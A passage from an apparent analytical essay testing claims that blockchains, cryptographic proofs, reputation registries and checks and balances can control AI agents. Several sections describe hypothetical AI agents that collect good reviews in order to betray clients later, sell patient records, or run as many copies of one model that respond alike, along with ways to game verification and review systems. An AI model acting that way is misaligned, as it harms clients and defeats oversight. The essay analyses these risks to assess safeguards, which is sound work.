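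However, if providers rarely cheat, a checker pays for many runs and rarely wins anything. Checkers may then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. Honest runs can also give different results. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that models normally compute with rounded numbers, so the result can change with the order of the additions or the number of requests the server handles at once. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a single different token can change every later one.

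*TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, tolerates such differences by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. The fingerprints take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without a false alarm. But the checker needs a copy of the model, and companies that sell access to closed models do not share them.

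### Proofs that a model produced the text

A zero-knowledge proof lets the clinic check the run without repeating it or seeing the model's parameters. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of parameters. After the model writes the leaflet, the provider expresses the model's entire computation as equations between whole numbers. The proof shows that the provider has values that satisfy all the equations for the committed parameters, the clinic's request and this leaflet.

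The clinic can check billions of steps quickly because the proof relies on random tests. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which checks a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so thirty rounds are enough for about a billion terms. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the prover answers with a simple polynomial that must be consistent with its previous answer. A prover that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial, and it goes undetected only if the random number falls on one of the few points where the false polynomial and the true one agree.

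Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, but the amount has fallen quickly. The table gives figures for zkLLM from the same article by Xia, Xu and Wang, and Solberg's figures for Sable. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens processed per second | Size of one proof | Hides the parameters |
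|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | No |

The three systems ran on different graphics processors, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model as FlashProve. At its measured rate, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

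Proving that a model ran as promised still takes far more computation than running it. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary serving, and checking one of its proofs takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for the clinic's instructions and an 800-word leaflet. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The clinic could easily afford that for one draft. If the agent made 200 such calls while preparing the leaflet, proving them all would cost $12.80.

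Providers do not yet offer such proofs to their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before FlashProve and Sable, found no such product at the four vendors it examined and described the cost as far too high to be commercially viable. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

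FlashProve and Sable also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Their equations need exact whole numbers, so both systems replace the original model with an integer version. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary runs matched the integer model's top choice at every token. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version, though quality would probably drop slightly. For two of the models Solberg tested, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

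Song's design runs the model as usual and proves only a random sample of its computations, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider used the model behind its own fingerprint. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider with secret parameters could exploit this. The provider advertises a large model but hides a small one inside it, and sets the remaining parameters so that whole layers pass their input through unchanged. It then pays only for running the small model. Its proofs remain valid because the large model's equations still hold. The clinic can protect itself by choosing an open model whose fingerprint anyone can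 compute. With a closed model, the pharmacist has to test the exact model behind the fingerprint, and each later proof then shows that her results still apply.

None of this makes the leaflet safe. If the promised model leaves out the warning about ibuprofen, the proof will still correctly show that the promised model wrote the leaflet. The agent may also have looked up the drug in an outside database, and Song explicitly says that the system does not prove such outside information is true.

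### Attestation by protected hardware

Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip, can establish which program ran with less computation. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads into the protected area and signs the hash with a secret key. The clinic checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. The survey by Xia and colleagues describes this as the approach industry has adopted most widely. It cites a design that took 1.09 times as long as normal to run an image-recognition model in a protected area. But the clinic has to trust the manufacturer and assume the key has never left the chip.

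In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted signing keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an operator could sign a false report that the promised model is running. The researchers' attack, TEE.fail, uses a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment costs under 1,000 dollars, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers also used the keys to get around Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

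SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the machine. That is a serious obstacle for an outsider attacking a guarded data centre, but it protects the clinic less, because the server may belong to the agent's operator, whom the clinic wants to check.

### Oracles and arbitrators

The leaflet's safety depends on facts about warfarin and on how patients will read the text. An oracle can record some relevant facts on the ledger, such as that a registered pharmacist has signed the text. The record proves only that the oracle's chosen reporters gave that answer. The contract relies on them having observed the fact correctly and not having been bribed. The parties pay the reporters' fees and, if others may contest the answer, wait longer for a result.

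The contract acts on a wrong report as it would on a correct one. Xia and colleagues mention a loss of $1.78 million at Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, after someone misconfigured its oracle. Reporters can also agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. In 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket traded more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that several news outlets called a suit. Holders of a token called UMA, who settle Polymarket's disputes by vote, ruled that he had not worn one. People who had seen the same photographs disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit, and a contract requiring an AI to be "safe" would rely on a much vaguer word.

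A human arbitrator, such as an independent pharmacist, can apply professional judgement to a vague term. Her ruling is an expert opinion, and she may overlook an error or favour the side that is more likely to hire her again. An hour of her time may also cost more than the leaflet, so the parties can't call on her for every small job.

Gans describes a way to do without an arbitrator if both parties know how good the work is. Suppose a safe leaflet is worth 150 to the clinic and an unsafe one is worth nothing, and the price is 100. If the clinic complains and the agent accepts the complaint, the clinic returns the leaflet, pays nothing and receives 10 in compensation. If the agent challenges the complaint, the clinic pays it a fine of 40. The clinic then either keeps the leaflet for 80 or returns it and receives the 10. If it returns the leaflet, the agent pays a fine of 80 to a third party.

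A clinic that complained about a good leaflet would keep it at this point, because 150 − 80 is more than 10. It would have paid 120 in total, which is 20 more than the price without complaining. A clinic with a bad leaflet would return it, leaving the agent 40 worse off than if it had accepted the complaint. Both sides therefore do best by being honest. A smart contract suits this scheme because it can hold the money for the fines in advance.

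But Gans had shipped goods in mind. The clinic can "return" a file and keep a copy, so it profits from returning even a good leaflet. The clinic also may not know how good the leaflet is, since a missing warning might be discovered only when a patient starts bleeding.

An AI judge is cheap enough to examine every job. Gans suggested that machine learning could act as an automated court, using sensor readings and other digital evidence to estimate whether a party had done what it promised. ERC-8033, one of the draft standards in Xia and colleagues' survey, would put questions to a council of AI agents. Each agent locks up a stake and commits to a hidden answer before any agent reveals its own, so they can't copy each other.

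But the clinic needed a judge because it could not tell whether an AI's work was good, and if the judge is also an AI, the clinic has the same problem with the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the agreed judge produced the verdict, but not that the verdict is right. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a dangerous omission 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority misses it 10.4% of the time. If they learned from the same texts and always overlook the same things, a majority still misses it 20% of the time.

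People can partly avoid this circularity by testing the judge on cases where they already know the answer. The pharmacist could delete warnings from 100 good leaflets, mix these with intact ones and count how many the judge catches. This would give the clinic an estimate of the detection probability *q*, which it needs to set the stake, and she could publish her results in ERC-8004's Validation Registry. She would need to run the test only occasionally, which would be much less work than reading every leaflet. However, her estimate covers only the kinds of error she thought to plant, and a writing agent that learns what the judge looks for may make other kinds.

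### Work that a program can check

Supporters of the proposal can reply that the leaflet is an unusually hard case and that many digital tasks can be fully checked. The clearest example is a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. AI systems already do this work at a very high level. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a computer-checkable version of a 129-page proof that had once taken months to verify.

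A client who wants a theorem proved can lock a reward in a contract that pays out if the checking program accepts the proof. She doesn't need to know which model found the proof or what hardware it used, because an invalid proof fails the check wherever it came from. For such jobs, claims 1 and 2 hold almost exactly as supporters state them. A timetable that has to satisfy a list of constraints is similar, since a program can test each constraint.

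The client still has to describe the job correctly. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is secure, but they do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Help Net Security points out that someone has to read the Lean statements to check whether they match. A client who pays for software that passes her tests runs a similar risk, because the software may fail in a situation she forgot to test.

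A program can also confirm that every dose in the leaflet matches a reference table and that all the warnings on a list are present. The clinic could automate these checks and pay the pharmacist only to look for dangers that nobody had put on the list and sentences that are accurate but easy for a worried patient to misread.

### Proofs about physical facts

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch on 9 November 2026, wants to extend cryptographic proofs to claims about the physical world. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £2.4 million from Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the programme aims to let AI agents negotiate and check each other's claims securely on people's behalf.

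CCTI gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent says that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records that would support these claims are confidential, and the two firms have never dealt with each other. Human auditors check such claims today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It plans to develop attestations that tie data to their source, and proofs that combine these attestations without disclosing the data. It hypothesizes that agents with such proofs could reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not.

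An electricity meter, for example, could sign each of its readings. The supplier could then prove that a year's readings add up to less than an agreed limit without revealing any of them. The manufacturer would no longer have to take the supplier's word for the total, but would have to trust the meter's maker and installer and assume that the factory has no second, unmetered supply. This could be worthwhile because an inspector can examine one meter and thousands of later proofs can rely on the result. In Gans's terms, the meter makes hard evidence easier to obtain, although he doubted that sensors would become a general solution. The signatures and proofs would work without a blockchain.

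The clinic could use similar tools to prove that a licensed pharmacist had approved the leaflet, without revealing her name. Patients would still have to trust that she had read it carefully.

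## Identity and reputation as a gate on machine behaviour

An agent that fails the clinic's check loses one payment. If other clients hear of the failure, the agent loses their business too, which could be a much heavier penalty. Claim 3 relies on this effect.

Swan argues that a machine, whatever its goal, needs resources that others control, such as computing time, data and payment services. The network would supply them only to agents in good standing, so even a malicious machine would have to behave well for as long as it needed them.

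Ethereum has no such gate. Before including a payment in a block, its validators check the signature, the serial number and whether the account can cover the cost, but not how the sender has behaved in the past. In practice, the gate would have to consist of many separate decisions, in which a seller, a client or a smart contract looks up an agent's record and refuses to deal with it if the record is poor. (Machines that can do without such partners are a problem for claim 4.)

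### What a good name has to be worth

In the earlier stake example, an agent earned 40 on an honest job and saved 60 by delivering nothing. Suppose there is no stake or escrow, so losing its reputation is the only penalty, and the agent expects fifty more jobs if it keeps its good name. Those jobs are worth 50 × 40 = 2,000. If half of all breaches are discovered, and nobody hires the agent after a discovery, a breach costs it 1,000 on average. That is easily enough to stop it from skipping a job to save 60, but not from selling customer records to a competitor for 10,000. Preventing that sale would take the prospect of at least 500 future jobs.

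The calculation changes if the agent can start again under a new name. Let *V* be the value of its future business and *R* the cost of obtaining an equally good reputation with a new identity. A caught agent accepts whichever loss is smaller. If a breach gains it *G* and comes to light with probability *q*, reputation deters the breach only when

*G* ≤ *q* × min(*V*, *R*).

If a new reputation costs 5, the expected penalty in the example falls from 1,000 to 2.50, so even saving 60 is worth the risk.

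A reputation gate needs identities that are hard to replace, and agents whose future business is worth more than what they could gain from any single betrayal. It also needs accurate records. If people who never hired an agent can review it, the agent can earn a good reputation without behaving well, and a rival can ruin the reputation of an honest agent. Reviewers must also use the same scale, because nobody can interpret an average that mixes scores out of 5 with scores out of 100.

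### ERC-8004 and its three registries

The best-studied attempt to build such records is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard from August 2025. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two ledgers with lower fees. The standard describes three registries, each a smart contract that anyone can read.

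The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that its owner can transfer. The ledger stores the number, the owner, the agent's payment address and a link to a registration file. Most of these files are also on the ledger, embedded in the link itself, and the rest are off-chain. The file contains the agent's name, a description, the web addresses of its services and the kinds of checking it supports.

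The Reputation Registry collects reviews. Any address can review an agent, except those of the agent's owner and operators. For each review, the contract stores a score and up to two labels for what the score measures, such as "uptime". Reviewers can add a link to an off-chain file with details of the job. They can withdraw a review later, but it stays visible. On request, the contract computes an average score for whichever reviewers and labels the enquirer selects. There is no official overall score.

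The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, each scored from 0 to 100. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the registry's developers withdrew it for rework and that the official deployment still lacked it in September 2026. The clinic's pharmacist therefore cannot yet use the registry to publish her tests of an AI judge.

ERC-8004 does not handle payments, but a reviewer can attach proof of a payment made through x402. The payer signs an authorisation containing the recipient, the amount and a unique number, so each payment leaves a distinct ledger entry that a review can cite. In the sequence Singh describes, a buyer's agent finds a seller in the Identity Registry, reads its reviews, agrees on the task, pays through x402 and posts a review with the receipt attached.

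The rules for reviewing have become looser since the first draft, in which an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this step and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but included a warning that fake identities could still inflate an agent's reputation. The contracts now in use require no authorisation and accept almost any number as a score. Agents can therefore no longer shut out dissatisfied clients by choosing their own reviewers, but reviewers can now rate an agent they have never dealt with.

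### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and five colleagues examined every registration and review on the three ledgers up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
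| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and on BNB Smart Chain most entries used the same stock description of a trading agent. Even the small shares with a valid file may overstate the number of working agents. The abstract describes the services as live, but the researchers counted any service listed in the file. An empty entry does not necessarily indicate bad faith, since a developer may reserve an identity before the agent is ready.

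The reviews did not use a common scale. Some reviewers recorded an agent's revenue, up to nearly $5,000, in the same field that others used for a rating out of 100. The scales differed even among scores with the same label. On Ethereum, half of the scores labelled "review" were 4 or lower, but others went as high as 100, so some reviewers were apparently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100.

Because the contract computes a plain average of almost unlimited numbers, one reviewer can set an agent's score at will. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single extra review of

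(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. A cap of 100 on scores would stop this trick, but most agents have so few reviews that it would not help much. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, even with the cap, one additional top score would lift the median agent to an average of 90.

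Very few reviews came with evidence that the reviewer had hired the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% cited neither a payment nor a task. During the period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base sent no payment of the kind x402 uses. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a figure of more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, so a shortage of payments does not explain why so few reviews cited one.

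### How the researchers flagged reviewers

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks on the registry, in which one party reviews through many false identities, by tracing how reviewers' addresses were funded. A new address needs some of the ledger's own currency before it can pay fees, so the researchers identified who had first sent each reviewer that currency, who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding chains led back to the same source, including sources that had funded reviewers on different ledgers.

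This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who buy their first ether from the same exchange and withdraw it to their own wallets may well have the same first funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges. They call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns, which is more cautious than the abstract's wording. The figure for BNB Smart Chain comes from only 76 reviewers, about 45 of whom were flagged. The method also misses operators who fund each wallet from a different source.

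The reviewers' funding suggests coordination, and their behaviour strengthens that evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of that ledger's total. Of these reviews, 73% gave a score of 70. On Base, an operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents the top score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards.

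Some of the flagged reviews may not be fraudulent. Where agents had both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Someone trying to make agents look good would be unlikely to give them 70 out of 100 thousands of times. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been automated rating services, or people trying to make the market look busy. In either case, the reviews would be poor evidence of an agent's conduct.

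### The price of a thousand false reviews

At the median cost, posting 1,000 false reviews costs $55 on Ethereum, $4.20 on BNB Smart Chain and $2.70 on Base. Posting each from a separate wallet costs somewhat more, because every wallet first needs funds. At the prices Zhang and colleagues give for October 2026, a plain transfer on Ethereum costs 0.5 to 2.6 cents, which adds $5 to $26 in fees for 1,000 wallets.

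A single review can usually push an agent past a score of 90, so Xiong and colleagues put the typical cost of an attack on Base at $0.0027. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of an attack. That is still very little to steal, and attackers would have more reason to manipulate the registry if it protected more money.

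An existing reputation can also be bought, because an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token. Singh warns that an owner can sell an old identity with a clean history, including its reviews. An agent can easily escape a bad reputation by moving to another ledger, because each ledger keeps separate reviews. Xiong and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two scores of 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base.

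In the formula, *R* is a few cents or dollars, so the registry in its current form gives a malicious machine almost no reason to behave well. It also gives little protection to a well-meaning machine, whose score a competitor can ruin for less than a cent. The standard's developers intended the registry only as a shared source of raw reviews, and expected other services to filter them and compute scores.

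### What has changed since May

The number of registrations has grown several-fold. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 by October 2026, while ASPERN, a website that monitors AI agents' finances, counted 941,317 that month. The two figures may cover different ledgers. Most entries seem to be empty, as only 22% of those ASPERN counted had a readable file. ASPERN tried to contact 2,579 computers listed as hosting agents, and 683 responded.

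The rules for reviews appear to be the same. Singh's guide from September describes a registry in which anyone can review any agent and proof of payment is optional, and it advises readers to ignore unfiltered averages. Developers have proposed several additions. One, ERC-8294, would let a client require checks from several independent operators instead of one (林, 2026, *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294*). EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes two more, both still drafts in October.

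### Repairing the reviews

Xiong and colleagues propose changes for each weakness they found. The registry should give every label a fixed unit and range, and hide agents that are not working. It should use the median instead of the average, so that one extreme score has little effect. Each review should cite a real payment or task. Reviewers should put up a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes the review. The registry should also limit the influence of any one reviewer or funder. On Base, one reviewer had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times.

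Fixed units would solve the problem of scale fairly easily. The median protects less against false reviews than it seems to, because an attacker can control it with about as many reviews as there are honest ones. Agents on Base had an average of 4.3 reviews, and five false ones there cost less than one and a half cents in total.

Even if reviews require proof of payment, an operator could hire its own agent from a second wallet, praise the work and get the money back, minus fees. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer proposes computing reputation from completed payments and forfeited deposits instead of opinions, arguing that nobody could fake such a record because every item in it is a transaction on the ledger. But the client and the agent in a real transaction might still belong to the same person. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the reviews that claimed proof of payment,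 the same share as among reviews with no evidence.

A stake would make false reviews expensive, but only if someone can tell them from honest ones. For the clinic's leaflet, that means finding out whether the work was good, which is the same problem as in claim 2. Limiting each funder's influence would force attackers to find many sources of money, but it would also make all customers of a large exchange share one small allowance of influence. Each of these measures still raises *R*, and together they might raise it from cents to many dollars, enough for small jobs like the historian's index.

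### Limiting losses instead of scoring agents

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve system limits how much money honest clients can have at risk, instead of evaluating agents by their reviews. Participants extend trust to each other in fixed amounts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the payer to the payee.

Suppose two honest participants have each extended 10 dollars of trust to members of a dishonest group, and no other honest participant trusts any of its members. Every payment from an honest client to the group has to use one of these two links, so honest clients can have at most 20 dollars at risk with the group at any time. The group can invent thousands of members who trust each other without limit, but this creates no new links from honest participants.

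A payment of 5 dollars reserves 5 dollars of capacity on every link in the chain. If the client is satisfied, the contract frees the capacity and adds 5 dollars to the client's direct trust in the agent. If she complains, the reserved capacity is permanently lost. If she says nothing before a deadline, the contract frees the capacity and leaves the trust as it was. Dishonest clients could complain about good work to destroy other people's trust. If chains are limited to six links, these clients can destroy at most 5 dollars of trust between honest participants for every dollar they pay to honest agents.

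In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. It grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler policies, one based on the number of good reviews and the other on the value of reported deals. Admitting a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, which is acceptable for a 50-dollar index but not for the tiny payments x402 is meant to handle.

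The protection also blocks honest trade where trust is scarce. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from real Ethereum transfers and tried to send 100 payments through it. Even with generous limits on the length and number of chains, half failed, mostly because the network did not contain enough trust to carry them. Nearly all payments went through in a larger and denser simulated network.

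To admit newcomers, the system relies on a set of founding participants who everyone has to assume are honest. A new agent can buy its first trust from one of them for a non-refundable fee of the same amount. Honest newcomers have to pay this fee too, but it means that a false identity with 50 dollars of trust costs 50 dollars, so creating one only to steal 50 dollars earns nothing.

The limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to losses over time. An agent that completes twenty jobs at 100 dollars each to a client's satisfaction earns 2,000 dollars of her direct trust, and could then take a single payment of 2,000 dollars and deliver nothing. If the missing warning in the leaflet is noticed only after the deadline, the agent can already use the same trust with the next clinic. The limit also covers only payments, so it does not restrict what the agent could earn by selling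 customer records to a competitor.

### Credentials from a known principal

The most direct way to make an identity hard to replace is to tie it to a person or company that already has one. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports an example from Indicio, which sells digital credentials. A traveller gives her AI assistant her frequent flyer login, and the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles without permission. The airline can see that someone redeemed the miles, but not whether the order came from her, her husband or a thief.

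Several companies began to sell remedies in 2026. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* describes a protocol that lets a website ask an agent whom it acts for and what that person has approved. A digital wallet on the person's device holds her verified legal identity and shows her the terms of the transaction, which she signs there. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches the terms. Constantin's *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (2026) reports that Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has joined a project with a similar aim.

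Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports that five US regulators issued a joint statement in September allowing banks to accept digital credentials when checking customers' identities. But the article also reports that 46% of more than 1,600 technical leaders surveyed still identified agents by shared keys, which work for anyone who steals them. In a separate test, about 80% of websites let agents with false identities through.

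Credentials support claim 3 much more than better averages do. A person can create a thousand keys in a minute, but she has only one legal identity, and a court can hold her liable for what her agent does. Registries could also use credentials to count each person's review only once. Some people would probably rent out their identities, but renting one would cost an attacker far more than a fraction of a cent.

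Developers in the *ERC-8004* thread point out that knowing an agent's principal does not establish what the agent is allowed to do. Some of them have drafted a further standard, ERC-8226, which would record on the ledger which principal has authorised an agent, for how long and up to what amount.

Credentials also weaken privacy. An agent that shows the same key everywhere lets websites track its owner, and whoever runs a central list of approved agents could see every transaction. Newer credentials can reduce the problem by proving only what the other side needs to know. For example, they can prove that a buyer is allowed to spend the price of the goods without revealing her limit.

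The more serious problem is that requiring agents to name a principal undermines the proposal itself. Swan imagined agents that act under pseudonyms, and Xu wants agents whose identities belong to no human, so neither kind has a principal to name. For agents that do have one, the law and the principal's own reputation supply most of the pressure to behave well, and a signed credential works without a blockchain.

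### A clean record when the stakes change

Even if all these repairs make reviews honest and identities hard to change, a record still describes the agent as it was when it earned the reviews. Singh notes that an update to the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour overnight. The credential does not reveal the change either. Hawkins (2026) observes in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that a secretly modified agent can use its key exactly as an honest one would. Clients could demand proof, by the methods described under claim 2, that the same model is still running.

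An agent can change its behaviour without its software changing. According to Swan, the gate makes malicious machines behave like well-meaning ones. If she is right, their records will look the same too. A clinic that finds 500 good reviews for an agent's leaflets learns that the agent has written good leaflets so far, but not whether it did so because it cares about patients or because it wanted more work.

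The difference matters once the agent has more to gain from dishonesty. Encouraged by the reviews, the clinic may give the agent access to patient records that a buyer would pay 10,000 for. If the agent's future business is worth 2,000, the same calculation that kept it honest now gives it a reason to sell the records. An agent about to shut down may betray the clinic for less, since it has no future business to lose. A malicious agent might spend a long time collecting good reviews just to get this kind of access.

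Supporters can reply that people present the same risk. A cashier with a spotless record may still empty the safe when she gets the key, so employers extend responsibility gradually. The comparison is fair, but employers know a good deal about how people respond to temptation and can usually assume that their employees will not all steal on the same day. A thousand agents running on the same model may all respond to the same opportunity in the same way, so their thousand clean records could provide little more evidence than one.

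A client can still use the gate safely if she limits each job so that an agent would lose more by betraying her than it could gain from the job. She would then have to withhold the most valuable jobs even from agents with perfect records, or find another way to control those agents.

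## Checks and balances among humans, machines and code

A client can also control an agent that has a perfect record by giving other parties the means to stop it. Claim 4, that spreading power among many parties keeps any one machine from dominating, relies on this kind of control.

Suppose a housing charity lets an AI agent spend its $2 million repair fund. A smart contract holds the money. The agent chooses builders and orders payments, but each payment is delayed 48 hours, during which five checkers, some human and some AI, can cancel it by majority vote. One day the agent orders a $300,000 payment for a roof repair that nobody has done.

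A check here means a separate party with its own interests that can see an act and block it. A checker who shares the agent's interests has no reason to stop a payment. A checker also needs to see the payment order and be able to cancel it.

A ledger shows all five checkers the order, the amount and the receiving address, but not the roof or who controls the address. The checkers can also block the payment, because the contract does not release the money early and cancels if a majority votes to. But the ledger cannot make the checkers independent. It records five keys, but one company may hold them all, or five AI checkers may run on the same model. Proof of stake makes influence expensive, which deters Sybil attacks, but it does not establish that those who pay for influence have different interests.

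### Many machines with different ends

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make the broadest case for checks among machines. They discuss artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that surpasses humans at every intellectual task. Other researchers had hoped to make the first such system safe by giving it the right goals. Peterson and her co-authors compare this to searching for a benevolent dictator, and doubt that philosophers will agree on what people really want before the technology arrives.

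Peterson and colleagues argue that anyone able to choose the first system's goals should also be able to stop it from taking over. They think it would be better to use that ability to release many AI systems at once, working for different owners and different ends. No system could then dominate, and most would do best by cooperating with the others. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers set institutions against each other because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing an ideal government. Such an arrangement is slow and often deadlocked, which Peterson and colleagues accept in order to avoid much worse outcomes.

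They add that civilisation already lives with superhuman intelligences in the form of corporations and states. This is only partly reassuring, because a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police, while a thousand copies of one AI model may all go along with the same plan. Machines that work for different owners may also share interests, such as looser limits on machines in general, whereas the factions that the Constitution set against each other were all human, and so were the parties to any compromise between them.

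Ethereum appeals to Peterson and her co-authors because it could misbehave only if a large majority of its participants acted in a way that everyone could see was illegitimate. This guards against false ledger entries, but the charity needs a check on false invoices. If the agent signs the $300,000 order correctly, validators have no reason to reject it, even if the invoice is false.

### Simple rules for cleverer agents

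Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested in a 2016 essay that blockchain designers and AI safety researchers face much the same problem. A blockchain's short, fixed rules have to control clever people who search for ways around them. Humans trying to control a superhuman AI would similarly be setting limits for something more intelligent than themselves.

Buterin described several safeguards that blockchain developers were trying. One is a delay that gives people time to respond before an action takes effect. Another is a group of curators with enough power to rescue a fund from an attack but too little to do serious damage themselves. The charity could give curators a key that pauses payments but cannot make any. A thief who stole the key could delay repairs for a while but could not take the money. Buterin also recommended having different teams build the same component separately,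 so that one team's mistake does not end up in every version.

If a rule is simple, programmers can sometimes prove that the code enforces it, for example that no payment leaves the fund in less than 48 hours. They still have to choose the rule carefully. If the contract delayed only payments above $10,000, the agent could avoid the delay by splitting the $300,000 into thirty equal payments. A limit on total daily spending would prevent this.

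The comparison works best when code can define the forbidden act precisely. Consensus rules only have to establish which transactions are valid and their order, and designers can assume that most validators want to make money. Code cannot precisely define "Spend the fund on necessary repairs at a fair price", and an agent can waste a great deal of money without breaking a spending limit. Unlike fixed rules, human supervisors can recognise a trick that nobody foresaw, but a clever machine can also talk them out of their suspicions.

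### Registries, stored ethics and separate branches

More elaborate designs try to constrain the machine with rules and institutions. In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson (2019) reviewed published lists of ways AI might become dangerous and looked for a remedy for each. This produced eleven "axioms", most of which use a ledger. The right-hand column of the table sorts them by the definition of a check given above.

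| Carlson's axiom | What it could add to a check |
|---|---|
| 1. Market licences for advanced AI technology | Power to block access |
| 2. Ethics stored on a ledger, where nobody can alter them | A public standard |
| 3. Morality, defined as no force or fraud, stored the same way | A public standard |
| 4. Behaviour control with these values at its root | Nothing, since it works inside the machine |
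| 5. Unique codes for hardware and software | Sight |
| 6. Components that report their settings and faults | Sight, and power to shut parts down |
| 7. Secure proof of identity | Sight |
| 8. Smart contracts | Power to block |
| 9. Encrypted software modules on a distributed network | Power to block access |
| 10. A record of which components the AI used | Sight |
| 11. Denying resources to offenders, helped by petitions | Power to block |

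None of the eleven axioms provides a checker with interests of its own. The closest is a twelfth axiom, on game theory and incentive design, which Carlson added in a version posted in June 2019. Storing ethics on a ledger does not make a machine follow them. The fourth axiom addresses this with control systems, which Carlson says may still need significant development before they can align a machine's values with human ones.

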